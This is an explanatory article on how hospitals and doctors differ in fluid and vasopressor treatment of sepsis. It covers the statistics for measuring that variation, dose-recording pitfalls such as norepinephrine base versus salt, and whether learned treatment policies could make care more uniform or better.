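# Variation in fluid and vasopressor treatment of sepsis, and whether data-driven methods can narrow it

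## Sepsis, fluids, vasopressors and variation in practice

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Pneumonia or a urinary infection, for example, becomes sepsis when organs such as the kidneys, liver or brain start to fail. Estimates of cases and deaths depend heavily on the method. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline, give about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis*, cite a model-based estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths for 2021, a pandemic year.

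Antibiotics treat the infection in sepsis, but many patients also have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs such as norepinephrine that work mostly by narrowing blood vessels. Hospitals and doctors differ in how much of each they give and when. One proposal for narrowing these differences is to have software learn from past patients' records which treatment to recommend.

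### Sepsis and septic shock

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so doctors look for failing organs in someone with a suspected infection. They usually use the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 (normal) to 4 (worst). Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, set the threshold for sepsis at a rise of 2 points or more. More than 10% of patients who reach it die in hospital.

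Singer and colleagues define septic shock as sepsis in which, despite adequate fluid, the patient has a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L and needs a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to keep mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 65 mm Hg or above. MAP is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg). More than 40% of patients who meet these criteria die in hospital.

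Lactate is a by-product of sugar metabolism that builds up when cells make energy without enough oxygen. In sepsis, a high level is an unreliable sign that blood is not reaching the tissues, although doctors have long interpreted it that way. Macdonald, Peake and colleagues (2022) note in *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock* that lactate can also rise because the cells' energy machinery is faulty or because stress hormones drive the liver to produce it. A high level predicts a higher risk of death but is a weaker guide to whether more fluid would help.

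The circulation part of the SOFA score depends on treatment as well as sickness. A MAP below 70 mm Hg scores 1 point, norepinephrine at up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute scores 3, and any higher dose scores 4. Two patients with the same low pressure can therefore differ by 2 points only because one doctor has started norepinephrine and the other has not, which makes SOFA an imperfect way to check that two hospitals treat equally sick patients. A revised version, SOFA 2.0, appeared in 2025 and covers a wider range of vasopressors, but Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, warn that the change may cause problems for established datasets and risk models, which are based on the original.

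### Why blood pressure falls

Blood pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and on how strongly the vessels resist the flow. As an approximation:

MAP ≈ cardiac output × vascular resistance

Sepsis can lower both cardiac output, the volume the heart pumps per minute, and the resistance of the blood vessels. Vessels widen because the body produces more nitric oxide, which relaxes their walls, and less of its own vasopressin, which tightens them. The muscle in the walls also responds less to the hormones that normally make it contract. Fluid leaks into the tissues because inflammation strips away the glycocalyx, a thin mesh on the vessels' inner surface that keeps water and protein in the bloodstream. A patient who has hardly drunk for two days is already short of fluid. As a result, less blood returns to the heart, and the heart pumps less. In some patients inflammation also weakens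 the heart muscle. Macdonald and colleagues describe the textbook case as wide vessels with a normal or even raised cardiac output, but add that real patients often have a mixture of these changes.

A bolus, a measured volume of fluid given quickly, refills the veins so that each heartbeat can eject more blood. Norepinephrine raises resistance by tightening the arteries. It also squeezes pooled blood out of the veins towards the heart and makes the heart contract harder, so it has some of the same effect as a bolus. A doctor can therefore often reach the same blood pressure with more fluid and less norepinephrine, or the reverse. The better mix depends on how empty the circulation is, which is hard to judge in an emergency department.

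### One patient, six hours

A hypothetical 60-year-old man, 1.70 m tall and weighing 80 kg, arrives with pneumonia and confusion. His blood pressure is 84/46 mm Hg, which gives a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of about 59 mm Hg, and his lactate is 3.5 mmol/L. In the first hours of treatment, called resuscitation, the team tries to restore his blood pressure and the blood flow to his organs.

A nurse takes blood for cultures, starts antibiotics and gives 500 mL of crystalloid, a solution of salts in water, followed by more boluses. The usual reference dose is 30 mL per kilogram within three hours, which is 2.4 L at his weight of 80 kg. If he were only 1.50 m tall, and so counted as obese, Prescott and colleagues would allow the dose to be calculated from an adjusted body weight, which would reduce it to 1.9 L. They also suggest "at least" 30 mL/kg, while the European intensive care society suggests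 "up to" 30 mL/kg. One doctor may therefore stop at 1.5 L and another continue to 3.5 L, and each could cite a guideline in support.

Too little fluid leaves the heart underfilled and the organs short of blood, while excess fluid collects in the tissues, including the lungs, where it makes breathing harder. Excess fluid also dilutes the blood and may damage the glycocalyx further. Macdonald and colleagues cite two randomised trials in Africa, one in children and one in adults, in which the groups given more fluid had more deaths. Malaria, anaemia and HIV were common among those patients and intensive care was scarce, so the results do not apply directly to a well-equipped hospital. Prescott and colleagues hold that fluid generally starts to cause harm at volumes far above 30 mL/kg, such as more than 50 mL/kg, which for this man would be more than 4 L.

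After each bolus, the team has to decide whether another would help. They look at the patient's pulse, urine output and capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to a fingertip after a firm press. A more direct check is to raise the patient's legs, which sends blood towards the heart, and see whether cardiac output rises. In one study that Macdonald and colleagues cite, only about 70% of the intensive care patients who received a bolus responded to it, and such gains typically fade.

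Suppose that after ninety minutes and 2 L of fluid, his MAP is still 60. One doctor starts norepinephrine now, while another first gives the remaining 400 mL and perhaps a further litre. The decision also depends on local arrangements. Hospitals have traditionally given vasopressors through a central line (a long catheter in a large vein), which takes time and skill to place, and usually in an intensive care unit. A hospital that lets staff start the drug through an ordinary drip in the arm can begin sooner, but the drug may leak and damage the tissue around the vein.

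Norepinephrine runs continuously from a pump, and the nurse titrates it, turning the rate up or down every few minutes to keep MAP near a target, usually 65 mm Hg. The patient starts on 0.05 µg/kg/min (4 micrograms a minute) and by the fourth hour needs 0.25 (20 micrograms a minute). Choosing a dose largely means choosing a target, since a doctor who prefers a MAP of 75 will have to use more drug. If the dose is too low, MAP stays below roughly 60 mm Hg, where blood flow to the organs falls along with pressure. If it is too high, the vessels can narrow so much that fingers, toes or bowel lose their blood supply, and the heart may develop an abnormal rhythm. In a trial that Prescott and colleagues cite, patients with a target of 80–85 mm Hg had more atrial fibrillation, a rapid and irregular heartbeat, than patients with a target of 65–70.

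In the sixth hour the norepinephrine dose is still rising, and the team considers adding a second drug. The usual choice is vasopressin, a hormone that constricts blood vessels through a different mechanism, with epinephrine usually added after it. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests adding vasopressin for patients on "escalating doses" of norepinephrine but does not specify a dose, so one doctor may add it at 0.1 µg/kg/min while another waits until 0.5.

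### Warranted and unwarranted variation

Doctors treating sepsis differ in how much fluid they give, when they start a vasopressor, which one they choose, at what dose, and when they add another. Macdonald and colleagues compare three large trials of early sepsis treatment whose participants were similar in age, severity of illness and lactate. In the Australian and New Zealand trial, about 21% of participants were already on a vasopressor when they enrolled, compared with 3% in the British trial. Total fluid differed little between patients under usual care in the American trial (4.4 L) and those in the Australian and New Zealand trial (4.3 L), when fluid given before enrolment is included. In the hours after enrolment alone, these patients received about 2.3 L and 1.7 L respectively.

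Practice variation generally means differences in treatment between hospitals or clinicians. *Finding Regions of Heterogeneity in Decision-Making via Expected Conditional Covariance* (Lim, Ji and colleagues, 2021) defines it more strictly, as existing where a different doctor would have made a different decision for the same patient. Nobody can observe this directly, because each decision in the records comes from one doctor. Researchers instead compare similar patients of different doctors, which misleads if some doctors see sicker patients in ways the records do not show.

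The study of practice variation is older than intensive care. *Attributing practice variation by its sources* traces it to 1937, when J. Alison Glover found unexplained differences in how often British schoolchildren had their tonsils out. In 1973 the American physician John Wennberg, who became the field's best-known figure, and Gittelsohn reported in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* that neighbouring communities in Vermont differed widely in the care people received and its cost. Bronner and Goodman (2022), in *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, recount that the researchers had divided the state into 13 hospital areas and expected to find places with too little care, but found large differences in hospital admissions and surgery that the needs of the population did not seem to explain. Areas that spent more did not have lower death rates. Wennberg called such variation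 unwarranted and attributed it to professional uncertainty, in which doctors followed their own convictions because they had no trials to show what worked.

Some variation is warranted because patients differ in their illnesses and preferences, and hospitals differ in their resources. A man with a failing heart may need less fluid than one who has been vomiting for days. A frail patient may refuse the intensive care that a long vasopressor infusion involves, and a doctor with no ventilator available has good reason to be careful with fluid. Differences in resources don't always justify differences in care, though. Bronner and Goodman describe how Boston's hospitals, which had more beds than New Haven's, admitted more patients for conditions where admission was discretionary, with virtually no difference in death rates between the two cities. Wennberg's group considered this kind of supply-driven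 care unwarranted. A shortage can make a cautious dose the right decision for the doctor on duty, but that doesn't make the shortage acceptable.

Unwarranted variation is variation that illness, preferences and sound evidence do not explain. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* criticises Wennberg for not analysing this remainder further. The remainder also includes variation whose causes nobody measured. If a doctor held back fluid because the patient's breathing looked laboured, and no one wrote that down, a later analyst will count a sensible decision as an unexplained one.

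### The proposal and its two claims

Hospital databases hold the blood pressures, laboratory results, fluid volumes, drug doses and outcomes of many thousands of patients with sepsis. A computer can learn a policy from these records, which is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment. Software would apply the rule to each new patient and show the doctor a recommendation, so similar patients would get similar advice in a university hospital and in a small rural one. A policy is more flexible than a fixed protocol because it can vary treatment with the patient's condition. *The evolution of sepsis care*, a 2026 review, credits uniform protocols with better early treatment but finds that they reach their limits after the acute phase, because patients with sepsis differ so much.

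The proposal claims that care would become both more uniform and better, and each claim needs separate evidence. Care would almost necessarily become more uniform if hospitals installed the same rule, measured and recorded the same things in the same way, and had clinicians who followed the advice. For care to improve, the recommended doses must also be better for patients than the doses they would otherwise have received. Lim and colleagues state that their method for finding variation does not determine whether the variation is good or bad.

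Eliminating variation in treatment can reduce or increase deaths, depending on which practice becomes standard. In a hypothetical example, two hospitals treat 1,000 patients each. One starts vasopressors early and 300 patients die; the other starts late and 340 die. If the patients are alike and timing accounts for the whole difference, making both hospitals start early would eliminate the variation and prevent 40 deaths, while making both start late would also eliminate it but cause 40 more deaths.

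In 2001 a small trial at a single hospital tested early goal-directed therapy, a protocol that prescribed large volumes of fluid and then drugs to reach set targets. In the trial, 30.5% of patients treated under the protocol died, compared with 46.5% of those given standard care, and the protocol entered international guidelines. Three later trials, which Macdonald and colleagues summarise, enrolled 3,723 patients at 138 centres and found no reduction in deaths compared with usual care. By then usual care already included early fluid, and death rates in every group were lower than in the 2001 trial's protocol group. On this evidence, a hospital that adopted the protocol at that point would have made its care more uniform without reducing deaths.

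Whether a learned policy aims at more uniform care or better care depends on how it is trained. Imitation learning trains a model to predict what clinicians did. At best, it offers every patient the typical treatment for someone in that condition, which would make care more uniform but improve it only where typical treatment is better than the local habit. Offline reinforcement learning searches past records, without trying anything on new patients, for the policy with the best estimated long-run outcome. It aims directly at better care, but its estimates come from patients whose doctors chose treatments for reasons that are often missing from the record.

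## How variation between hospitals is measured

### Why a raw range misleads

Studies of practice variation often report a range. In *Variation in Initial Fluid Resuscitation Volume and Type in Patients With Sepsis* (2024), the share of patients who received 30 mL/kg of fluid within six hours of arrival ranged from 24% to 82% across Michigan hospitals. Doctors' choices probably account for part of a range like this, but part would remain even if every doctor followed the same rule. For example, a hospital whose patients more often have heart failure will tend to give less fluid.

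Rates at small hospitals also vary by chance. If every patient at every hospital had a 50% chance of receiving the full dose, about one in nine hospitals with only 10 patients in the study would still show a rate of 20% or less, or of 80% or more. With 400 patients each, about 95% of hospitals would show a rate between 45% and 55%. The range from the lowest rate to the highest depends on only two hospitals, often small ones, and tends to widen as a study adds hospitals.

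### The multilevel model

A multilevel model separates the hospital's contribution from the patients' characteristics and from chance. Aoyama, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects*, build one in steps, starting from an ordinary logistic regression. Take a yes-or-no treatment, such as starting a vasopressor within six hours. If its probability is p, its odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. The regression predicts the natural logarithm of the odds from what the records show about the patient:

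log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × lactate + β₂ × age + …

Each coefficient β is the change in the log-odds when that characteristic rises by one unit. Under this equation, two patients with the same lactate and age have the same chance of treatment wherever they are. The multilevel version adds a hospital effect, u:

log(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁ × lactateᵢⱼ + β₂ × ageᵢⱼ + … + uⱼ

Here i stands for the patient and j for the hospital. The effect uⱼ is positive if hospital j treats similar patients more readily than average and negative if less readily. The model assumes these effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². The standard deviation σ measures how much hospitals differ after adjustment for the recorded characteristics. Because σ is in log-odds, which few people can picture, researchers usually convert it into one of two other numbers.

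### ICC and median odds ratio

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of total variation that lies between hospitals. For a quantity such as litres of fluid, it is the variance between hospitals divided by the total variance. If the standard deviation is 0.5 L between hospital averages and 1.5 L between patients in the same hospital, the ICC is 0.25/(0.25 + 2.25), or 0.10.

Yes-or-no treatments need an extra step, because the variation between patients is not on the log-odds scale. The usual solution is to imagine a continuous inclination to treat behind each decision, with treatment starting once the inclination passes a threshold. The patient-level part of this inclination has a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29. This gives:

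ICC = σ²/(σ² + π²/3)

The median odds ratio (MOR) compares two patients with the same recorded characteristics in two randomly chosen hospitals, dividing the higher odds of treatment by the lower. It is the median of this ratio over all such pairs. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* sets out the derivation. The difference between two hospital effects has a variance of 2σ², and the median size of a normally distributed difference is 0.6745 times its standard deviation. Since 0.6745 × √2 is about 0.954:

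MOR = exp(0.954σ)

An MOR of 1 means that hospitals do not differ. An MOR of 3.28 has a natural logarithm of 1.19, and dividing that by 0.954 gives a σ of about 1.25. The ICC is then 1.55/(1.55 + 3.29), or about 0.32. The last column below shows the range of treatment probabilities across the middle 95% of hospitals for a patient who would have a 50% chance of treatment at an average hospital.

| MOR | σ | ICC | Chance of treatment |
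|---|---|---|---|
| 3.28 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 8% to 92% |
| 2.19 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 17% to 83% |

Hospitals can treat the same patient very differently even when the ICC is only 0.17. The MOR is easier to interpret, but it is easy to overstate because it compares odds, not probabilities. Aoyama and colleagues cite a study of 79 Ontario hospitals with an MOR of 3.51 for medical consultation before surgery, and explain it as a patient at one hospital being 3.51 times more likely to get a consultation than a similar patient at another. That is roughly right only for rare treatments. If a patient has a 40% chance of a consultation at one hospital, an odds ratio of 3.51 means a 70% chance at the other, which is less than twice as likely.

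The ICC also depends on which patients a study includes, because it is a share of their total variation. Admon, Wunsch and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital Contributions to Variability in the Use of Intensive Care Units*, analysed 348,462 older Americans with any of six conditions. The hospitals' share of the variation in intensive care admission rose from 7.4% to 17.6% after adjustment for patient and hospital characteristics, and the MOR rose from 1.77 to 2.33. Adjustment can therefore reveal differences between hospitals as well as remove them, for instance if the hospitals that admit most readily have less sick patients. Part of such a rise can also be an artefact, because a logistic model fixes the patient-level variance at 3.29. Explaining more of the differences between patients then scales up the model's other estimates, including the variance between hospitals.

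Both measures are imprecise when a study has few hospitals. In *Resuscitation in the First 3 Hours of Sepsis-Induced Hypotension*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) estimated an ICC of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.30) for compliance with a treatment bundle at 34 centres. By the formulas above, that interval corresponds to an MOR of 1.6 to 3.1.

### Estimates for small hospitals

A multilevel model can also estimate the effect of each individual hospital. It pulls these estimates towards the average, and pulls hardest on hospitals with few patients, which statisticians call shrinkage. Approximately, it multiplies a hospital's raw deviation from the average, in log-odds, by

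σ²/(σ² + s²)

where s is the standard error of that hospital's own figure. Suppose σ is 0.82 and the average hospital treats half its patients. A hospital that treated 8 of 10 has a raw deviation of 1.39 and an s² of about 0.63. The multiplier is 0.52, which lowers the estimated rate from 80% to about 67%. A hospital that treated 160 of 200 has a multiplier of 0.96, and its estimate barely moves, to 79%.

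Wedekind, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, show how much shrinkage can reduce the measured variation between hospitals, though for deaths rather than treatments. They studied about 35,500 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock in 1,174 German hospitals, or about 30 per hospital. The middle half of hospitals had risk-adjusted 90-day mortality between 44.3% and 65.5% before shrinkage, and between 50.7% and 55.9% after it. The true spread probably lies between the two, because shrinkage also makes small hospitals that really are unusual look ordinary. σ is therefore a better measure of the overall variation than the spread of the shrunken estimates.

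Some researchers leave out the smallest hospitals, which can change the question a study answers. Admon and colleagues analysed 1,120 hospitals and excluded 1,394 because they had very few intensive care admissions for at least one condition. In a study of how hospitals give vasopressors, Munroe (2025) instead combined sites with fewer than 10 patients each, then checked how dropping those sites affected the results.

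### Predicted and observed spread

Another method predicts each patient's treatment from their recorded characteristics, using data from all the hospitals together. Averaging the predictions within each hospital shows how much hospitals would differ if only these characteristics mattered. The researcher then compares this predicted spread with the observed one.

The comparison has to allow for chance, which makes hospitals' average real doses vary more than their average predicted doses. Suppose the predicted hospital averages for fluid have a standard deviation of 0.1 L and the observed averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 L. If each hospital has 25 patients whose volumes vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 1.5 L, chance alone contributes a standard deviation of 1.5/√25, or 0.3 L, to the hospital averages. Subtracting the predicted and chance variances from the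 observed variance (0.25 − 0.01 − 0.09) leaves 0.15, so hospitals differ by a standard deviation of about 0.39 L for reasons other than recorded patient mix and chance.

*Variability in usual care fluid resuscitation and risk-adjusted outcomes* applies the same idea to individual patients. It predicts how much fluid each of 33,831 ventilated patients in shock would receive on the first day, and counts a volume within 1.5 L of the prediction as expected. The difference between the actual and predicted volumes also depends on the doctor's preference and on anything about the illness that the database lacked, so it doesn't isolate the hospital's influence.

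### What remains after adjustment

Some of the variation that remains after applying either method is unwarranted, and some reflects sensible responses to unrecorded illness. Such illness inflates the measured difference between hospitals if it is more common at some than at others. For example, one hospital may receive patients whom smaller hospitals could not stabilise. These patients may arrive with the same blood pressure and lactate as patients elsewhere, but their new doctors reasonably start vasopressors sooner because earlier treatment has already failed.

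If all hospitals followed the same practice, but unrecorded severity shifted their average log-odds of treatment by a standard deviation of 0.5, the model would count that shift as a hospital effect and give a median odds ratio (MOR) of 1.61. In a study with an MOR of 2.19, removing the same amount of variation would lower the MOR to about 1.86, provided that severity varied independently of practice. Nobody knows how much unrecorded severity contributes in a real study, so researchers cannot separate its effect from that of practice in a measured MOR.

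Adjustment can also remove variation that should be measured. Norepinephrine use raises the SOFA score, so adjusting for a score taken after treatment began partly adjusts for the treatment. Admon and colleagues adjusted for the fraction of each hospital's beds that were in intensive care. This helps in studying what else affects admissions, but it removes the effect of bed supply, which Wennberg considered a main source of unwarranted care.

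### Time windows, earlier fluid and body weight

Differences in how treatment is recorded can look like differences in care. Suppose two hospitals each give 2.4 L, one within two hours and the other at a steady rate over six. Their totals are 2.4 L and 1.2 L at three hours but equal at six. The comparison also depends on when the window starts. Chen and colleagues counted three hours from the onset of low blood pressure, whereas the Michigan study counted six from arrival. In the Michigan count, a patient whose pressure falls five hours after arrival has only one hour left to receive the full dose. Deaths can distort totals over longer windows, since a patient who dies after ten hours cannot receive a full day's fluid.

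Fluid given in the ambulance or at a previous hospital is often missing from the receiving hospital's records. A referral centre can then seem to restrict fluid because its patients had already received it before they arrived. Fluid given before enrolment accounted for most of the apparent gap between the American and Australasian trials in the previous section. Hjortrup, Haase and colleagues (2016), in *Associations of Hospital and Patient Characteristics with Fluid Resuscitation Volumes*, counted fluid from 24 hours before patients entered the trial and analysed resuscitation fluid separately from total fluid input. Total input can include fluid used to give drugs and nutrition, which has little to do with a decision to resuscitate.

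Doses per kilogram depend on which weight the researcher uses. Ideal body weight is calculated from height and sex. For the hypothetical 1.70 m man in the previous section, it is about 66 kg, compared with his actual 80 kg. If he receives 2.2 L, that is 33 mL/kg of ideal weight but 28 mL/kg of actual weight, so he meets the 30 mL/kg standard only if the study uses ideal weight. If he weighed 130 kg, he would need 3.9 L by actual weight but still 2 L by ideal weight. Hospitals with heavier patients will therefore appear to undertreat more often when a study uses actual weight.

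### Several vasopressors on one scale

To compare patients on different vasopressors, researchers convert each drug into the dose of norepinephrine with a similar effect on blood pressure, and add the results. Kotani, Di Gioia and colleagues (2023), in *An updated “norepinephrine equivalent” score in intensive care*, list nine formulas, including their own, which begins:

Norepinephrine equivalents = norepinephrine + epinephrine + dopamine/100 + 0.06 × phenylephrine + 2.5 × vasopressin + …

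Vasopressin doses are in units per minute, and doses of the other drugs shown are in µg/kg/min. The conversion factor for vasopressin comes from two large trials that measured how much less norepinephrine patients needed when they received vasopressin. Other factors have weaker support. Kotani and colleagues set the one for methylene blue arbitrarily, because no trial had compared its potency with that of other drugs.

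The choice of formula can change which of two patients appears to receive more vasopressor. Suppose one patient receives 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and 0.03 units/min of vasopressin, while a patient at another hospital receives 0.35 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine alone. The second patient's total is 0.35 under all three formulas considered here. The first patient's total is 0.325 under the updated formula, 0.40 under a 2013 formula that multiplies vasopressin by 5, and 0.25 under a formula from a 2019 trial that leaves vasopressin out. The first patient's total is therefore higher than the second's only under the 2013 formula. A study could rank hospitals that add vasopressin early as heavy or light vasopressor users depending on the formula it uses.

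### Norepinephrine as base or as salt

Even the norepinephrine dose can be ambiguous, because some hospitals record the weight of the active molecule, called the base, and others record the weight of the salt it is sold as. Manufacturers use a salt because the base dissolves poorly in water, and the salt weighs more. According to *Position Paper on the Reporting of Norepinephrine Formulations in Critical Care* (Wieruszewski, Leone and colleagues, 2024), written for the American and European intensive care societies, 1 mg of base equals 1.22 mg of norepinephrine hydrochloride, 1.89 mg of bitartrate or 2 mg of tartrate.

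If an 80 kg man receives 20 micrograms of norepinephrine base a minute, a hospital in a country that records doses as base will enter 0.25 µg/kg/min. A hospital in a country that records them as tartrate will enter 0.50 for the same infusion. An analyst who compares the two databases without converting the doses will wrongly conclude that doctors in the second country use twice as much norepinephrine. The error can also affect adjustment for severity, because a true dose of 0.08 µg/kg/min scores 3 points on the SOFA scale but 4 if it is recorded as 0.16.

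In an international trial of angiotensin II, another vasopressor, European patients entered on higher norepinephrine doses than patients in North America and Australasia (Abril, Khanna and colleagues, 2018, *Regional differences in the treatment of refractory septic shock*). Severity scores also differed between the regions, so the gap could come from sicker patients, different practice, different units or some mixture.

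The mismatch also biases a model trained on pooled data. If patients in the two countries fare equally well, the model will estimate the same survival at recorded doses of 0.25 and 0.50, and will underestimate how closely dose is related to risk. If the second country has better survival for an unrecorded reason, such as more nurses per patient, the model may estimate that doubling the dose saves lives. A doctor in the first country who followed a recommendation of 0.50 would then give twice as much drug as similar patients received in either country.

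Whether a recorded norepinephrine dose refers to base or a salt affects predicted mortality most at high doses. Morales, Wendel-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of norepinephrine dose reporting heterogeneity on mortality prediction*, used data on 4,086 patients with septic shock from MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive care stays at a Boston hospital that reports norepinephrine as base. They converted the doses to each salt and predicted mortality again. At a recorded peak dose of 0.1 µg/kg/min, predicted mortality was 27% if the dose referred to base and 24% if it referred to tartrate. At 1 µg/kg/min, it was 83% for base and 54% for tartrate.

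Titrating to a blood pressure target at the bedside corrects much of the confusion between norepinephrine base and salt, but it does not correct rules that depend on the dose figure itself. The 2021 sepsis guidelines put the usual point for adding vasopressin at 0.25–0.5 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Mongardon, de Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Norepinephrine formulation for equivalent vasopressive score*, calculate that for an 80 kg adult this could mean anything from 1.2 mg an hour, if the lower figure is read as base, to 4.8 mg an hour, if the higher is read as tartrate. Kotani, Landoni and colleagues (2023), in their *Response to* that letter, say nobody knows whether the guideline writers meant base or salt, but think base is more likely.

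Wieruszewski and colleagues recommend that hospitals, researchers and manufacturers all report doses as base. Doses can be converted by multiplication or division if the formulation is known. ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, an international trial of septic shock treatment, had each centre state its formulation so that the trial database could convert doses automatically. Doses in old records are harder to convert because the formulation may not be known. In a survey of intensive care doctors in 75 countries, half did not know which formulation their unit used.

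## How much hospitals and doctors differ, and why

### Fluid volume

Patients with sepsis in American hospitals receive very different amounts of fluid, and their recorded illness explains little of the difference. *Moderate IV Fluid Resuscitation Is Associated With Decreased Sepsis Mortality* (Corl, 2024) analysed 190,682 patients at 612 hospitals. Given the patients' characteristics and severity of illness, 95% of average volumes should have fallen between 3.6 and 4.5 L by the end of the first hospital day. The actual range was 1.7 to 7.4 L, about six times as wide. Corl traced the excess variation mainly to differences between doctors within hospitals rather than between hospitals.

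Chance can't plausibly explain all of the excess. If the averages follow a normal distribution, the observed range implies a standard deviation of about 1.45 L. Even if each average came from only ten patients, whose volumes varied around their predictions with a standard deviation of 3 L, chance would contribute a standard deviation of about 0.95 L. Subtracting the predicted and chance variances would still leave a standard deviation of about 1.1 L, some of which could reflect differences in illness that the database did not record.

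*Variation in Initial Fluid Resuscitation Volume and Type in Patients With Sepsis* covers 65 Michigan hospitals from November 2020 to July 2023. Patients were eligible for the 30 mL/kg dose if, within three hours of arrival, they had a systolic pressure (the upper figure) below 90 mm Hg, had a lactate of at least 4 mmol/L, or were receiving a vasopressor. Trained staff read the patients' charts, so researchers could exclude people with a clear reason to receive less fluid, namely end-stage kidney disease, a badly narrowed aortic valve or a markedly weakened heart. Of 5,439 eligible patients, 59.2% received the full dose within six hours.

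The range of 24.2% to 81.9% across the Michigan hospitals is based on raw rates and includes hospitals with as few as 10 eligible patients, so the two extremes may be partly due to chance. An average-sized hospital, with about 84 eligible patients and a true rate of 59.2%, would usually have an observed rate between 49% and 70%.

Keijzers, Macdonald and colleagues (2020), in *The Australasian Resuscitation In Sepsis Evaluation*, followed 591 patients at 70 emergency departments in Australia and New Zealand between September 2018 and January 2019. All had a systolic pressure below 100 mm Hg despite at least 1 L of fluid. The middle half of patients received between 3.0 and 5.7 L in total, including fluid given before enrolment and in the 24 hours after it, and the full range was 1.0 to 12.2 L. Part of this spread reflects how ill the patients were. The quarter who received the most fluid in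 the first six hours after enrolment had a median lactate of 2.8 mmol/L, compared with 1.8 in the quarter who received the least. The study had too few patients per hospital, about eight, to separate the hospitals' contribution to the spread, and Keijzers and colleagues do not estimate it.

European evidence that hospitals differ in how much fluid they give comes from a trial of two resuscitation fluids in 26 Nordic intensive care units, but the data date from 2009–2011. Hjortrup and colleagues analysed 654 of the trial's patients, who received a median of 7.3 L of resuscitation fluid from the day before enrolment to the third day after it. Volumes still differed between hospitals after adjustment for age, weight, lactate, surgery and organ failure, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). University hospitals gave 825 mL less than others (95% confidence interval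 150 to 1,500 mL), but this gap disappeared when the researchers left out fluid given before enrolment, which general wards record less carefully. The main analysis excluded patients who had died or left intensive care by the third day.

In a more recent study, hospitals accounted for only 4% of the variation in 24-hour fluid volume after adjustment (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%). The study, *Variation in Fluid and Vasopressor Use in Shock* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), recorded the care of 1,639 patients at 34 hospitals, nearly all American, between September 2017 and February 2018. About 60% of the patients had septic shock, and the rest had low blood pressure from other causes, such as bleeding or heart failure.

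Hospitals' average fluid volumes can differ noticeably even if hospitals account for only 4% of the variation. In the Australasian study, patients' total volumes had a standard deviation of about 2 L. If hospitals accounted for 4% of that variance, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 L, and the middle 95% of those averages would span about 1.6 L.

The Michigan hospitals look further apart than the 34 in the shock study partly because the registry scores them on the share of patients who receive the full 30 mL/kg, which can turn a small difference in volume into a large difference in compliance. If doses at each hospital were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mL/kg, a hospital averaging 32 mL/kg would give the full amount to 58% of its patients, and one averaging 27 mL/kg would give it to 38%. For a patient with an ideal weight of 66 kg, those averages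 differ by only a third of a litre. Hospitals may also give different volumes in the first six hours but similar totals over 24. The hospitals in the shock study were all academic centres, which may resemble one another more than Michigan's hospitals do.

### Type of fluid, and removing it

Hospitals also differ widely in which fluid they use. Guidelines suggest balanced crystalloids, which are closer to blood in salt content than normal saline is. Of the 10,070 patients in the Michigan registry who received more than 3 L of fluid within 48 hours, only 13.9% received at least three quarters of it as balanced fluid. This share ranged from zero at some hospitals to 75.5% at another. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain this range, because few patients with sepsis have a condition that rules out balanced fluid. Hospitals' stock and doctors' habits are more likely causes.

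In *A cross-sectional survey of Chinese anesthesiologists’ understanding of fluid resuscitation recommendations* (2026), respondents named availability, their department's convention and the international sepsis guidelines as the strongest influences on their choice of fluid. These self-reports may differ from what drives their decisions at the bedside.

Teams also differ in whether they remove fluid once a patient has recovered from shock, using dialysis or diuretics (drugs that increase urine output). *Fluid Overload and Deresuscitation Practices in Michigan ICUs* (2024) covers 1,545 patients who survived intensive care between December 2021 and December 2023. By the time they moved to a general ward, 39% had gained at least 5% of their body weight, and this share ranged from 14% to 63% across hospitals. The share who received diuretics or dialysis around the time of that move ranged from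 0% to 50%.

Treatment to remove fluid was almost unrelated to weight gain. About 26% of patients without overload received it, compared with about 25% of those who had gained more than 10%. Treatment without weight gain is not necessarily a mistake, because patients may need dialysis for failing kidneys or diuretics for an existing heart condition. Hospital weights are also unreliable, since staff may estimate by eye the weight of a patient who arrives on a trolley. Still, if doctors were mainly treating overload, the patients who gained the most weight should have received treatment more often.

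### Whether and when to start a vasopressor

In the 34-hospital study, 69% of patients received a vasopressor within 24 hours. Chen and colleagues estimated the hospitals' share of variation, called the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), at 0.14 for whether a patient received a vasopressor and 0.10 for the total dose. Both figures are higher than the 0.04 for fluid, but the difference is only suggestive because their confidence intervals (0.06 to 0.30 and 0.05 to 0.19) overlap with fluid's. The ICC for a yes-or-no treatment also depends on an assumed underlying scale of inclination to treat, which makes the comparison less certain.

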